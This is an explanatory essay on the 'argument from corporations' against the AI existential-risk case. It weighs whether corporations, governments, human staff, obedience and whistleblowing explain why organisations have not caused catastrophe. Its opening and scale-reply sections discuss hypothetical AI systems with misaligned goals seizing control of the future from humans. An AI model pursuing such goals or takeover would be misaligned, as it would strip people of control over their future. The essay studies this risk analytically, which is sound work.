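# Why Large Organisations Have Not Destroyed the World, and Whether the Reasons Apply to AI

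## What is the argument from corporations, and what is a defeater?

The argument from corporations is an objection to a common case for existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI). That case holds that AI systems more capable than people will probably pursue goals, that those goals will be bad for humans, and that the systems will be able to achieve them. But corporations already pursue goals, their goals often differ from the public's, and a large firm can do things that no single person can. If the reasoning is sound for AI, it should also be sound for corporations, but it seems to give the wrong answer about them, since few people expect a corporation to end humanity.

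Katja Grace set out the objection step by step in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. She wrote it as a list of holes in the case for AI x-risk, and warned that others might already have filled some of them.

### The AI case with "corporation" substituted

The case that Grace starts from has three steps.

1. Superhuman AI systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, and machine-learning training may produce it even where nobody intends it.
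2. The outcomes these systems aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Goals that are both useful and safe are hard to find, goals that are useful for a while and then deadly are easy to find, and nobody knows how to give a system exactly the goal they have in mind.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it from humans. They might do this quickly, or by gathering power and resources over time.

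She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Goal-directed behaviour is profitable in business, so a corporation will probably be goal-directed. A corporation whose sole objective is revenue might profit for a time and then gather enough influence to harm society openly. A set of such corporations, each far more intelligent than an individual, would gradually gain control of the future.

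The swap is less artificial than it looks, because the stock example of a dangerous AI goal already comes from business. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a fuller 2024 restatement by Grace and two colleagues at a research group on the future of AI, describes a system whose sole objective is to increase a company's revenue. Like a ruthless firm, the system ignores ethics and obeys only the laws that are still too expensive to break.

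Grace admits that a couple of pieces of the AI argument do not carry over to corporations, but judges that they are not integral. She does not list them. The most likely candidates are the reasons that mention machine learning, since nobody trains a corporation on data, and perhaps the "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which a system keeps improving its own intelligence. The argument can still be applied to corporations without these pieces. Economic value alone gives a reason to expect goal-directed corporations, and step three needs only one of its two routes, so a slow accumulation of power would be enough. However, the corporate version is weaker from the outset for people who worry about AI mainly because of the fast route.

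### Goal-directed, misaligned, catastrophic

In the three steps, a system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some outcome, adjusting what it does to get there. AI Impacts deliberately makes this requirement weaker than having a consistent utility function, a single scoring of all possible outcomes that governs every choice. Humans make inconsistent choices but still count as goal-directed because on the whole they steer towards some outcomes and away from others, and corporations count for the same reason.

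Grace doubts that this weak notion of goal-directedness is enough to support the argument about AI. A system that always maximises one utility function has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, potentially including all the resources there are, so a very wide range of goals becomes deadly. A system that merely tends to produce some outcome need not take every opportunity to produce it. If step one establishes only the weak kind of goal-directedness while step two relies on the strong kind, the argument has a gap. Corporations are a familiar example of something that can be goal-directed in the weak sense but not the strong one.

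A system is misaligned if its goals differ from those of the people it affects or the people in charge of it. Employees are misaligned with their employers to some degree, and voters with one another, so misalignment alone does not make a system deadly. Grace similarly argues that if an AI's values fell within the range over which humans already differ, its rule would be no worse in expectation than rule by other people. The three steps do not establish how far outside that range a system's values must fall before the result is a disaster.

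An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains that a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow, because it would leave out a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. An organisation could therefore cause an existential catastrophe without killing everybody, by making its own rule permanent. This complicates any appeal to the historical record because, as Greaves notes, an observer who lived shortly after a global takeover could not be certain whether it would last.

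### The logic of the objection

The objection has a form that logicians call modus tollens: if P, then Q; Q is false; therefore, P is false. The full argument is as follows.

1. If the three steps are enough to make an existential catastrophe probable, then corporations, which satisfy all three, will probably cause one.
2. Corporations will probably not cause one.
3. Therefore the three steps are not enough.

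An argument "proves too much" when the same reasoning would also establish something that people have good grounds to reject. This form of argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the AI case as it stands has to reject one of the two premises. Rejecting the second means accepting that corporations, or large organisations more generally, do threaten human survival, and the existence of nuclear-armed states gives that position some support. Grace does little to defend the second premise. She observes that people do not generally consider the problems with corporations "existentially deadly", which is a report of opinion. Rejecting the first premise means finding something about corporations that the three steps leave out.

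The AI case deals in probabilities, so the objection is stronger against people who are more confident of catastrophe. Suppose that the three steps, wherever they hold, give a chance r of catastrophe, and that on the rival view the chance is close to zero. A record without catastrophe then multiplies the odds in favour of the three-step view by 1 − r. Someone who puts r at 95% must cut those odds to a twentieth of what they were. Someone who puts r at 10% multiplies them by 0.9, a small change, because they already largely expected humanity to survive alongside corporations. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that any catastrophe would have happened by now, which is doubtful if corporations gather power slowly. But they fit Grace's own conclusion. She regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

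### Defeaters

The missing fact about corporations is a defeater, a fact that blocks the step from an argument's premises to its conclusion in a particular case. Philosophers use the word more broadly, for anything that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a factory visitor sees widgets that look red and concludes that they are red. The superintendent then explains that red lamps are shining on the widgets to reveal hairline cracks. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance no longer gives the visitor a reason to think so.

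The philosopher John Pollock called this an undercutting defeater, because it is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, as when someone thinks they see a sheep in a field and the owner tells them there are no sheep there. If a fact only undercuts the corporate version of the argument, then the three steps fail to establish a danger, but corporations could still be dangerous.

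Grace offers three possible reasons why corporations have not destroyed the world. The first is human staffing. A corporation relies on living people to decide, carry out orders and keep it running, so it is possible to hold it back to some extent. (The comparison with AI is clearest for firms that people run, because a firm that handed its decisions to AI systems would blur it.) The second is that corporations may lack the collective intelligence, which is the problem-solving ability of a group as distinct from that of its members. The third is that they may lack the coherence, which is the degree to which one consistent set of goals can explain what a system does.

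Strictly speaking, only human staffing is a fact that the three steps leave out. A corporation that is not smart enough to take control of the future fails step three, and one that is not coherent enough is not goal-directed in the strong sense that step two relies on. In practice, all of them can still be called defeaters, because the AI case as people usually state it mentions none of them. Grace objects that if such facts are what save the world from corporations, then the original argument "needs to make reference to these things", and in a way that lets them apply to corporations and not to AI.

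### Two tests

To rescue the case for existential risk from AI, a defeater must explain why organisations have not caused an existential catastrophe, and it must be absent in AI. Pointing out a difference between corporations and AI systems is not enough by itself.

A well-known example in epistemology, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how a candidate can fail the first test. A witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother then says that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin was at the library. Her testimony seems to undermine what the witness knows, until it emerges that she is a compulsive liar and the twin does not exist. She did say those things, but her saying them has no bearing on who took the book. Likewise, humans do staff corporations, but if staff nearly always went along with harmful orders, having human staff would not explain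 the record.

The two tests give four possible results.

| | AI systems lack the feature | AI systems share the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **The feature explains the record of organisations** | The AI case survives, with the absence of the feature as an added premise. Corporations fall outside it. | The feature blocks both arguments. It protects people from AI as it protects them from corporations. |
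| **The feature does not explain the record** | The difference is real but irrelevant. The objection stands until someone finds a better explanation. | The feature gives no help to either side. |

Many differences between corporations and AI systems are irrelevant to the argument. For example, corporations file annual accounts and AI systems do not, but nobody thinks this is why corporations haven't destroyed the world. The top right cell deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an answer to the objection may apply to AI as well. Someone who argues that corporations are too incoherent to be dangerous must also show that AI systems will be more coherent. If they turn out to be no more coherent than corporations, the same argument is a reason to worry less about AI.

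In practice, neither test will give a clear yes or no. A feature might explain only part of the record, or do so only in combination with another feature, and AI systems might have the feature now and lose it later. The list of candidates may also be incomplete. Grace describes the world in which her objection holds as "something like the current world", where the goals of powerful organisations overlap with human goals enough for many people to favour their existence, and other organised groups can keep the resulting problems under control. Overlapping goals and rival groups are both possible explanations of the record, but neither is among her three defeaters.

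### A reply from scale

Defenders of the AI case answer that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It can outperform individuals, but it draws on a relatively small number of people, who only partly share one another's values and lose a great deal to poor coordination. These defenders conclude that groups of people cannot extend their abilities as far as AI systems can.

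The answer works best if defenders also change the third step. In the version that Grace attacks, an AI system need only be somewhat more capable than the best human, and many corporations meet that standard. Defenders can instead argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity as a whole, because people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as an end to all disease, and compete with rivals who also have AI systems. Corporations never become that capable, so the argument no longer applies to them. This change puts the qualification in the argument itself, as Grace asked.

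This repair makes the AI case depend on a forecast that AI systems will outgrow the whole of humanity, and, as AI Impacts points out, the humans in that comparison will have the latest technology, including other AI systems. The remark about numbers is also weaker than it sounds. Grace puts the workforce of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at a hundred thousand people, a tiny fraction of the world's population at the time. A small group with the right technology can be a very large threat, so the reply has to depend on the limits of what groups of humans can invent and coordinate. Some who give this reply concede that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but they expect this to happen far more slowly than AI improves, if at all.

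The objection appeared again two years later in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). It is listed there among the counterarguments to the first argument, with the comment that "we need an explanation" of why human groups such as corporations are not an existential risk. The group's fuller restatement includes it as the last of seven counterarguments, in a single sentence, and offers no answer.

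That restatement does suggest a possible defeater. AI Impacts assumes that nobody takes special action to reduce the risk from AI, because the argument is about what would happen by default. Corporations, by contrast, operate under laws, courts and regulators, many of which exist because of the harm that corporations can do. A defender of the AI case could argue that the record of corporations shows what happens under restraint, and is little evidence of what either corporations or AI systems would do without it.

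### Three uses of the comparison

People who compare corporations to misaligned superintelligences (systems far more intelligent than humans) draw at least three different lessons from the comparison, and they tend to divide along political lines. Some conclude that corporations are the real threat and that society should control them much more tightly or even abolish them. In terms of the modus tollens, they reject the second premise and argue instead that the three steps are enough for danger, that corporations satisfy them, and that corporations are therefore dangerous.

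The modus tollens removes one argument for expecting a catastrophe from AI, but it does not show that there will be none. Some people go further than this allows and see no reason to worry about AI if misaligned superintelligence resembles corporations. They point to the enormous growth in wealth and well-being over the last few centuries, in which corporations played a large part, with side effects that they consider minor. However, AI systems might lack whatever has kept corporations tolerable.

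Others take a more practical view. They grant that corporations cause problems but think societies have learned to control them well enough to benefit from them, and they hope to learn from the methods that worked. AI Impacts includes a suggestion of this kind in its reply to the worry that humans will lose control to more competent machines. Companies are more competent than individual people, yet people avoid being overpowered by them, and people could likewise keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make the systems compete for users. Whether such methods would work on AI depends on why they work on companies, and in particular on how much they rely on the people inside those companies.

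## Is it true that large organisations do not threaten human survival?

The argument from corporations works only if corporations will probably not cause an existential catastrophe, and Grace supports that premise with little more than common opinion. If the premise is false, the three defeaters have nothing to explain.

One reply to Grace is that she should compare AI with governments rather than companies. People expect the largest risks from AI to come from the most powerful systems, so the fair comparison is with the most powerful organisations, which are governments. No company comes close to the US or Chinese government in size or power. Governments also look more dangerous on both routes in step three. Their nuclear arsenals could kill a large part of humanity quickly, and some of them have gathered enormous power over people and used it disastrously. Companies might look just as dangerous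 if they were in charge. No government would let a firm keep nuclear weapons, but some firms might well keep them if they could.

### Nuclear war

Estimates of the danger from nuclear weapons depend heavily on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters both questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 experts in various fields and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another before giving their final answers. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, later asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters about a much smaller catastrophe. The median answers were as follows.

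| Outcome caused by nuclear weapons | Asked in | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 2024 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years, by 2100 | 2022 | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 2022 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 2% |

The experts judged extinction about a fifteenth as likely as the loss of a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters about a fiftieth. Forecasters in the tournament pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands were unlikely targets. They disagreed most about nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked out sunlight. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that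 a global war would.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war by 2120 at 0.1%. In *The Precipice Revisited*, an update from about 2024, he said one reason for not going higher was that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, nor a solid account of how such a war could end civilisation for good. He also thought the danger had grown since the book. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to lapse in early 2026 with no option to renew it, and he expected stockpiles to rise after falling since 1986. If they rise far enough, his reason for the low figure will no longer hold.

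None of these numbers is precise. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of a disaster killing more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050 at 1.83%. Those who answered two years later put the chance of one killing 10 million by 2045 at only 1%. The smaller disaster has to be at least as likely as the larger one over the same period, and five extra years are too few to explain the difference. The groups were not the same and the news had changed, but the mismatch suggests that a twofold or threefold difference between estimates means little here. There is also no good way to tell whether the experts or the superforecasters are closer to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 tournament questions that had come due, and reports almost no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about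 long-term risk.

Even the highest expert median is far below 50%, so the premise is true if it means only that organisations will probably not end humanity. It is false if it means that they pose no threat. The defeaters therefore only have to explain why the risk is low, not why there is none.

Nuclear war also fits the three steps poorly. In the AI case, the danger comes from a system that achieves its goals. No government aims for nuclear war, which would more likely start through threats between rivals or a false alarm. The specialists Williams and colleagues surveyed thought six policies, including a secure crisis line between leaders and reviews to prevent accidental use, would together halve the risk. Yet the median specialist gave the crisis line only a 15% chance of being set up. This looks like a failure of rival states to coordinate, and a person could believe that nuclear weapons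 threaten humanity without accepting any of the three steps.

### Lasting totalitarian rule

A permanent totalitarian state would fit the steps much better. It would pursue goals that most people reject and take control of the future away from them. This would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity did not go extinct.

So far, these regimes have been short-lived. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population but ruled for only four years, and the Nazis ruled Germany for 12. In a 2005 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether their short lives were inherent or accidental. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, attributes them to foreign enemies, resistance at home, and the loosening of control after a dictator dies or steps down. If that is right, such regimes are not inherently short-lived, because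 one could in principle overcome all of these.

80,000 Hours roughly estimates that, over the next century, there is a 25% chance that new technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries to use it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.3%. Caplan's estimate, which he repeated for Econlib (2008), was 5% for a world totalitarian government that emerges within a thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, this is about 0.5% a century, which is close to the 80,000 Hours figure, although Caplan's estimate also includes regimes that last a thousand years and then fall. His 5% estimate would drop to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rise to 25% if only one country were left. Caplan wrote that readers who feared for their future because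 of his work were taking him too seriously.

These estimates are hard to use against Grace, because the technology in the first step of the calculation is mostly AI. According to 80,000 Hours, most and possibly all of the plausible routes to permanent totalitarian rule involve advanced AI. Autonomous weapons would remove a dictator's need for obedient soldiers, and an AI system could keep enforcing the dictator's wishes after they died. Anyone who cites this danger to show that organisations threaten humanity is assuming that AI will be extremely powerful. That is a weaker assumption than that AI systems will seize control themselves, but a sceptic about AI may not accept it.

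### The case against companies

Some writers think companies are dangerous even without help from governments. The novelist Charles Stross, in his 2017 talk *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, called corporations "slow AIs", meaning artificial, goal-seeking systems that have long been changing the world to suit their goals. He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. The same year, Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that technology executives who fear an AI with a single ruthless goal are describing how their own companies behave.

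The obvious example is the fossil-fuel industry. Exxon's scientists warned the company about global warming in the late 1970s, and it later funded groups that cast doubt on the science. Fossil-fuel companies profited for decades from a product that harms people all over the world, and used some of the profits to delay a response, which is close to what the corporate version of step two predicts.

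The usual reply is that grave harm is not existential harm. Most of the existential risk from climate change lies in the extreme cases, and Ord thinks these have become less likely. Emissions are now heading for a level between the lowest two of the four standard scenarios, well below the worst one. Climate scientists have also narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The improved outlook for emissions is partly the result of deliberate efforts to cut them, so it is as much evidence about the people who opposed the fossil fuel industry as about the industry itself. Company rule has also killed people on a vast scale, for example in the East India Company's territories, without bringing humanity anywhere near extinction.

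Grace gives a reason to expect harm to stop short of human extinction. She imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. In her scenario, people buy incredible amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everybody is never the best way to sell more. Her argument seems even more plausible for real companies, which need living customers. It is less convincing against a slow loss of control, in which companies gain influence over laws, the press and politics until nobody can take that influence back.

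### How much a clean record proves

Grace also appeals to the record when she discusses AI directly. She finds it unlikely at first sight that a superhuman AI could rapidly destroy the world, because no other entity has ever done so. The strength of this inference depends on how long the record is and what could have gone wrong during it. We can roughly calculate that strength using the example of nuclear weapons.

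Nuclear-armed states have existed for 81 years, from 1945 to 2026, without a nuclear catastrophe on the scale that the tournament asked about. The simplest way to turn this into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and that beforehand every possible value of its chance seemed equally likely. Its chance on the next trial is then

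(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With *s* = 0 and *n* = 81, this gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. One upper limit is the yearly chance *p* at which 81 years without an event would have a 5% probability. Solving (1 − *p*)^81 = 0.05 gives about 3.6%. Some of the tournament's forecasters approximated this limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials.

The next table shows what different yearly chances would imply, if they stayed constant.

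| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 99% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 5%. But it does little to separate 0.1% from 1%, a difference that matters a great deal, because 81 years without a catastrophe are only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. The tournament experts' 8% by 2100 works out at roughly 0.11% a year, about a tenth of Laplace's figure, so their estimate must rest on something besides the number of years.

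They had good reason to look further, because Laplace's assumptions are doubtful here. Before any evidence, the rule puts the chance of catastrophe in the first year at one half, which is implausibly high. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to chances near 0% and 100%, and lowers the final estimate to 0.6%. Laplace's rule also treats all years alike, although in 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons, and far too few to kill a tenth of humanity. Starting the count in 1960 instead leaves 66 years without a catastrophe and raises the upper limit to 4.4%.

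The estimate also depends on which event is counted. Most forecasters in the tournament took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, but some counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons. If Hiroshima and Nagasaki count as one event, Laplace's rule gives a 2.4% chance of hostile use each year. Others used near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and false alarms in which individual officers helped to avert a launch. They listed the incidents and gave each one a chance of ending in war. They had to guess which incidents counted and how dangerous they were, and some incidents may still be secret. It is also unclear whether near misses should raise or lower the estimate, since a long list could mean that the world has been lucky or that its safeguards work.

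A further problem is that nobody would survive to record human extinction. People look back on a history in which humanity did not die out, whether their world is dangerous or safe. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper, and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risks that would have prevented them from existing. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that the absence of past extinction is no evidence of safety.

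In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the supposed bias. A thought experiment by John Leslie shows why survival might be evidence of low risk. A prisoner faces a firing squad, all the marksmen fire, and he finds himself alive. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, because his survival is much more likely if they did. Similarly, people are more likely to be alive in 2026 if the yearly risk of extinction has been low. The two sides disagree about whether people should take their own existence for granted or treat it as part of the evidence.

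This dispute matters less for nuclear war than it might seem, because if the forecasters are even roughly right, the great majority of nuclear catastrophes would leave survivors who could write about them. The absence of any such catastrophe is therefore fairly ordinary evidence about the risk. It also limits how high the risk of extinction could plausibly be, since a nuclear war that killed everybody within a few years would count as a catastrophe by the tournament's definition.

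Companies have a longer record, but it is weaker evidence. No company has ended humanity in the 424 years since the Dutch East India Company was founded in 1602, which by Laplace's rule gives a risk of about 0.2% a year. But for nearly all of that time, no company could have ended humanity if it had tried, so those years are no evidence about what companies would do with that power.

### Companies that build AI

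AI developers may be the first companies to acquire such power. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Ord, the race to build advanced AI changed that year from a contest among laboratories to one among the largest companies on Earth. Laboratories that had been cautious and fairly academic now depended on corporate partners for computing power, and those partners wanted products quickly.

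If the AI case is right, some corporations do threaten human survival through what they build. Anyone who accepts that case will think that AI companies might well cause an existential catastrophe, so using the second premise of the argument from corporations against them assumes that they are wrong.

Grace's objection can avoid this circularity if its premise covers only what companies do without advanced AI, such as selling oil, lobbying governments and buying up competitors. The three steps still apply, and most people do not expect those activities to end humanity. The narrower premise is easier to defend, but it gives no reassurance about AI companies.

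A company does not need a terrible goal to be dangerous in this way. Ord thought it entirely possible that an accident at a single laboratory doing well-meant virus research caused the Covid pandemic and killed more than 25 million people, though he noted that credible investigations were about evenly split. Ord and others also expect competition to make AI developers cut corners on safety. People inside a company can sincerely fear what they are building and still carry on because they expect a rival to build it first.

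## Does human staffing stop organisations from doing catastrophic harm?

Human staff could hold an organisation back in four ways. Members may refuse an order because they think it is wrong. They may refuse because the plan would kill them along with everybody else. They may leak the plan to outsiders who can stop it. And whatever its members want, an organisation depends on living people, since a company has no income without workers and customers, and a government has little without taxpayers. Grace suggests that human staffing keeps corporations in check. She could mean any of these, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

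Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, relies mostly on self-preservation. It accepts that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have acted psychopathically towards the outside world. But even a tobacco company consists of people who "might balk at being e.g. turned into paperclips". The entry concedes that a board of directors might somehow bring itself to press a button that did this to everyone, including the directors. Most firms rarely behave this way, however, because all the directors, employees and shareholders would have to act together against their own interests.

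Tobacco also shows the limits of the argument that human staff prevent catastrophic harm. The World Health Organization attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco, and the industry has never had trouble finding staff. People who would refuse to help cause human extinction, which would kill them too, may still be willing to sell cigarettes.

### People who refused

The two most famous cases of restraint both involve Soviet officers and nuclear weapons. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade,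 happened to be on board and helped persuade him to surface instead. Other veterans of the mission have disputed how close the captain came to firing.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He did not trust the system, and he reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false reports.

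One person in the right place can matter a great deal, but the cases of Arkhipov and Petrov are weaker evidence about conscience than people often assume. Both men judged, correctly, that no attack was under way. Neither refused to fight a war that his government wanted, and the Soviet leadership did not want to start one by mistake. They saved an organisation from an error, whereas the argument about AI concerns systems that achieve their goals. It was also partly luck that they were there. Petrov later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues might well have reported an attack.

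Armed forces also try to remove people who might refuse. The US Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training to launch nuclear missiles, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

The best evidence that people refuse orders on a large scale comes from mass protests. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is partly because soldiers and police are more willing to disobey orders when a crowd is unarmed and large enough to include people they know. Campaigns that won over some of the security forces were much more likely to succeed.

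It is hard to tell how much of this is cause and how much is effect, because soldiers also desert governments that already look finished. Governments also need only enough people to do the job, so they can get around refusals by choosing who carries out their orders. Bahrain's rulers survived huge protests in 2011 with the help of police recruited from abroad and troops from Saudi Arabia. In China in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. A court martial sent him to prison, and the army went in under other officers.

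### People who obeyed

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tried to measure obedience in experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. Each participant sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. An experimenter told him to give a man in the next room a stronger shock after each wrong answer in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first version Milgram published, 26 of 40 participants went up to 450 volts. None stopped before 300 volts, when the actor pounded on the wall.

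Milgram's later variations are more relevant to organisations. When the participant did only a supporting task and somebody else pressed the switches, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Most people in a large organisation are in that position, because few of them do harm directly. But when two actors posing as participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 people continued to the end. Open refusal can evidently spread, which gives leaders a reason to keep dissenters apart.

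These experiments have serious problems. The psychologist Gina Perry found in Milgram's archive that the experimenter often departed from his script to pressure people who wanted to stop, and that many participants doubted the shocks were real. In a 2020 reanalysis, she and three colleagues reported that participants who fully believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. The share of people who would knowingly torture a stranger is therefore probably lower than Milgram's 65%.

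This does not mean the effect was an illusion. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication. After 150 volts, when the actor demands to be let out, 28 of 40 people were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in the matching version of Milgram's study. Burger ended each session at that point to protect the participants, so nobody knows how far they would have gone.

Two other psychologists, Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, think Milgram's participants continued because they believed in the scientific purpose of the experiment, not because they felt bound to follow orders. If so, a worthy mission could make an organisation's staff less likely to refuse to do harm.

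*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, studies a case in which everyone knew the harm was real. It draws on the post-war interrogations of 210 former members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of just under 500 men, many of them middle-aged and from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów and shoot the women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

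About a dozen men accepted. Others dropped out or hid after the shooting started, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day. In all, it shot at least 38,000 people and forced about 45,000 more onto trains to the Treblinka extermination camp. Browning estimated that between 10% and 20% of the men avoided killing. He knew of no documented case in which the authorities severely punished a German for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

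Browning attributed the men's participation mainly to conformity and deference to authority. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same files for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), attributed it mainly to antisemitism. Their disagreement hardly matters to the question of restraint. At least four-fifths of the men took part although they had a fairly safe way out, and the few who refused did not save the victims, because there were enough others to carry out the killings.

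### How likely is a leak?

A leak needs only one dissenter, so it could stop a plan that most of the staff support. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the model applies to any organisation with something to hide.

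Suppose that *N* people know a secret, and that each of them has a small chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of a random process. The chance of exposure within *t* years is then

*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

This formula is correct only if *N* stays the same. Grimes originally applied it to shrinking groups as well, and found that the chance of exposure eventually fell as the conspirators died. That cannot be right, because *L*(*t*) is the chance that the secret has come out at any time so far, and a secret that is out stays out. Five weeks later, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication by *t* with an integral:

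*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*(*s*)] d*s*).

With the correction, *L* can only rise. His results for groups of constant size did not change. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected form.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

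- Edward Snowden revealed the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency after about six years. With 30,000 staff, *p* is at least 4.09 in a million per year.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years before Peter Buxtun exposed it. With 6,700 staff, *p* is at least 4.20 in a million.
- Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI about six years after he began to complain to his superiors. With 500 staff, *p* is at least 245 in a million.

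Grimes used the lowest figure to be generous to the conspirators. The next table applies the lowest and highest figures to groups of three sizes.

| People who know | Within 1 year, lowest rate | Within 10 years, lowest rate | Within 1 year, highest rate | Within 10 years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 20% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 33% | 60% | over 99.9% |

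At the lowest leak rate per person, a secret shared by 10,000 people has about a 4% chance of leaking each year, roughly a thousand times the chance for a secret shared by ten. If an organisation can do something catastrophic with a small team, leaks offer hardly any protection.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. Grimes counted whole workforces because he did not know how many people were really in on each secret, which makes his estimate of *p* too low. But he could study only secrets that came out, which may make it too high. He acknowledged both problems, and also that *p* must vary with how committed the insiders are. People also do not act independently, since one whistleblower can encourage others and one harsh punishment can silence them. Finally, the expression in square brackets in the formula can never exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year can never exceed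 63%, even if a million people know. This barely affects the figure for 10,000 people at the lowest rate, but it makes the highest figures in the table too low.

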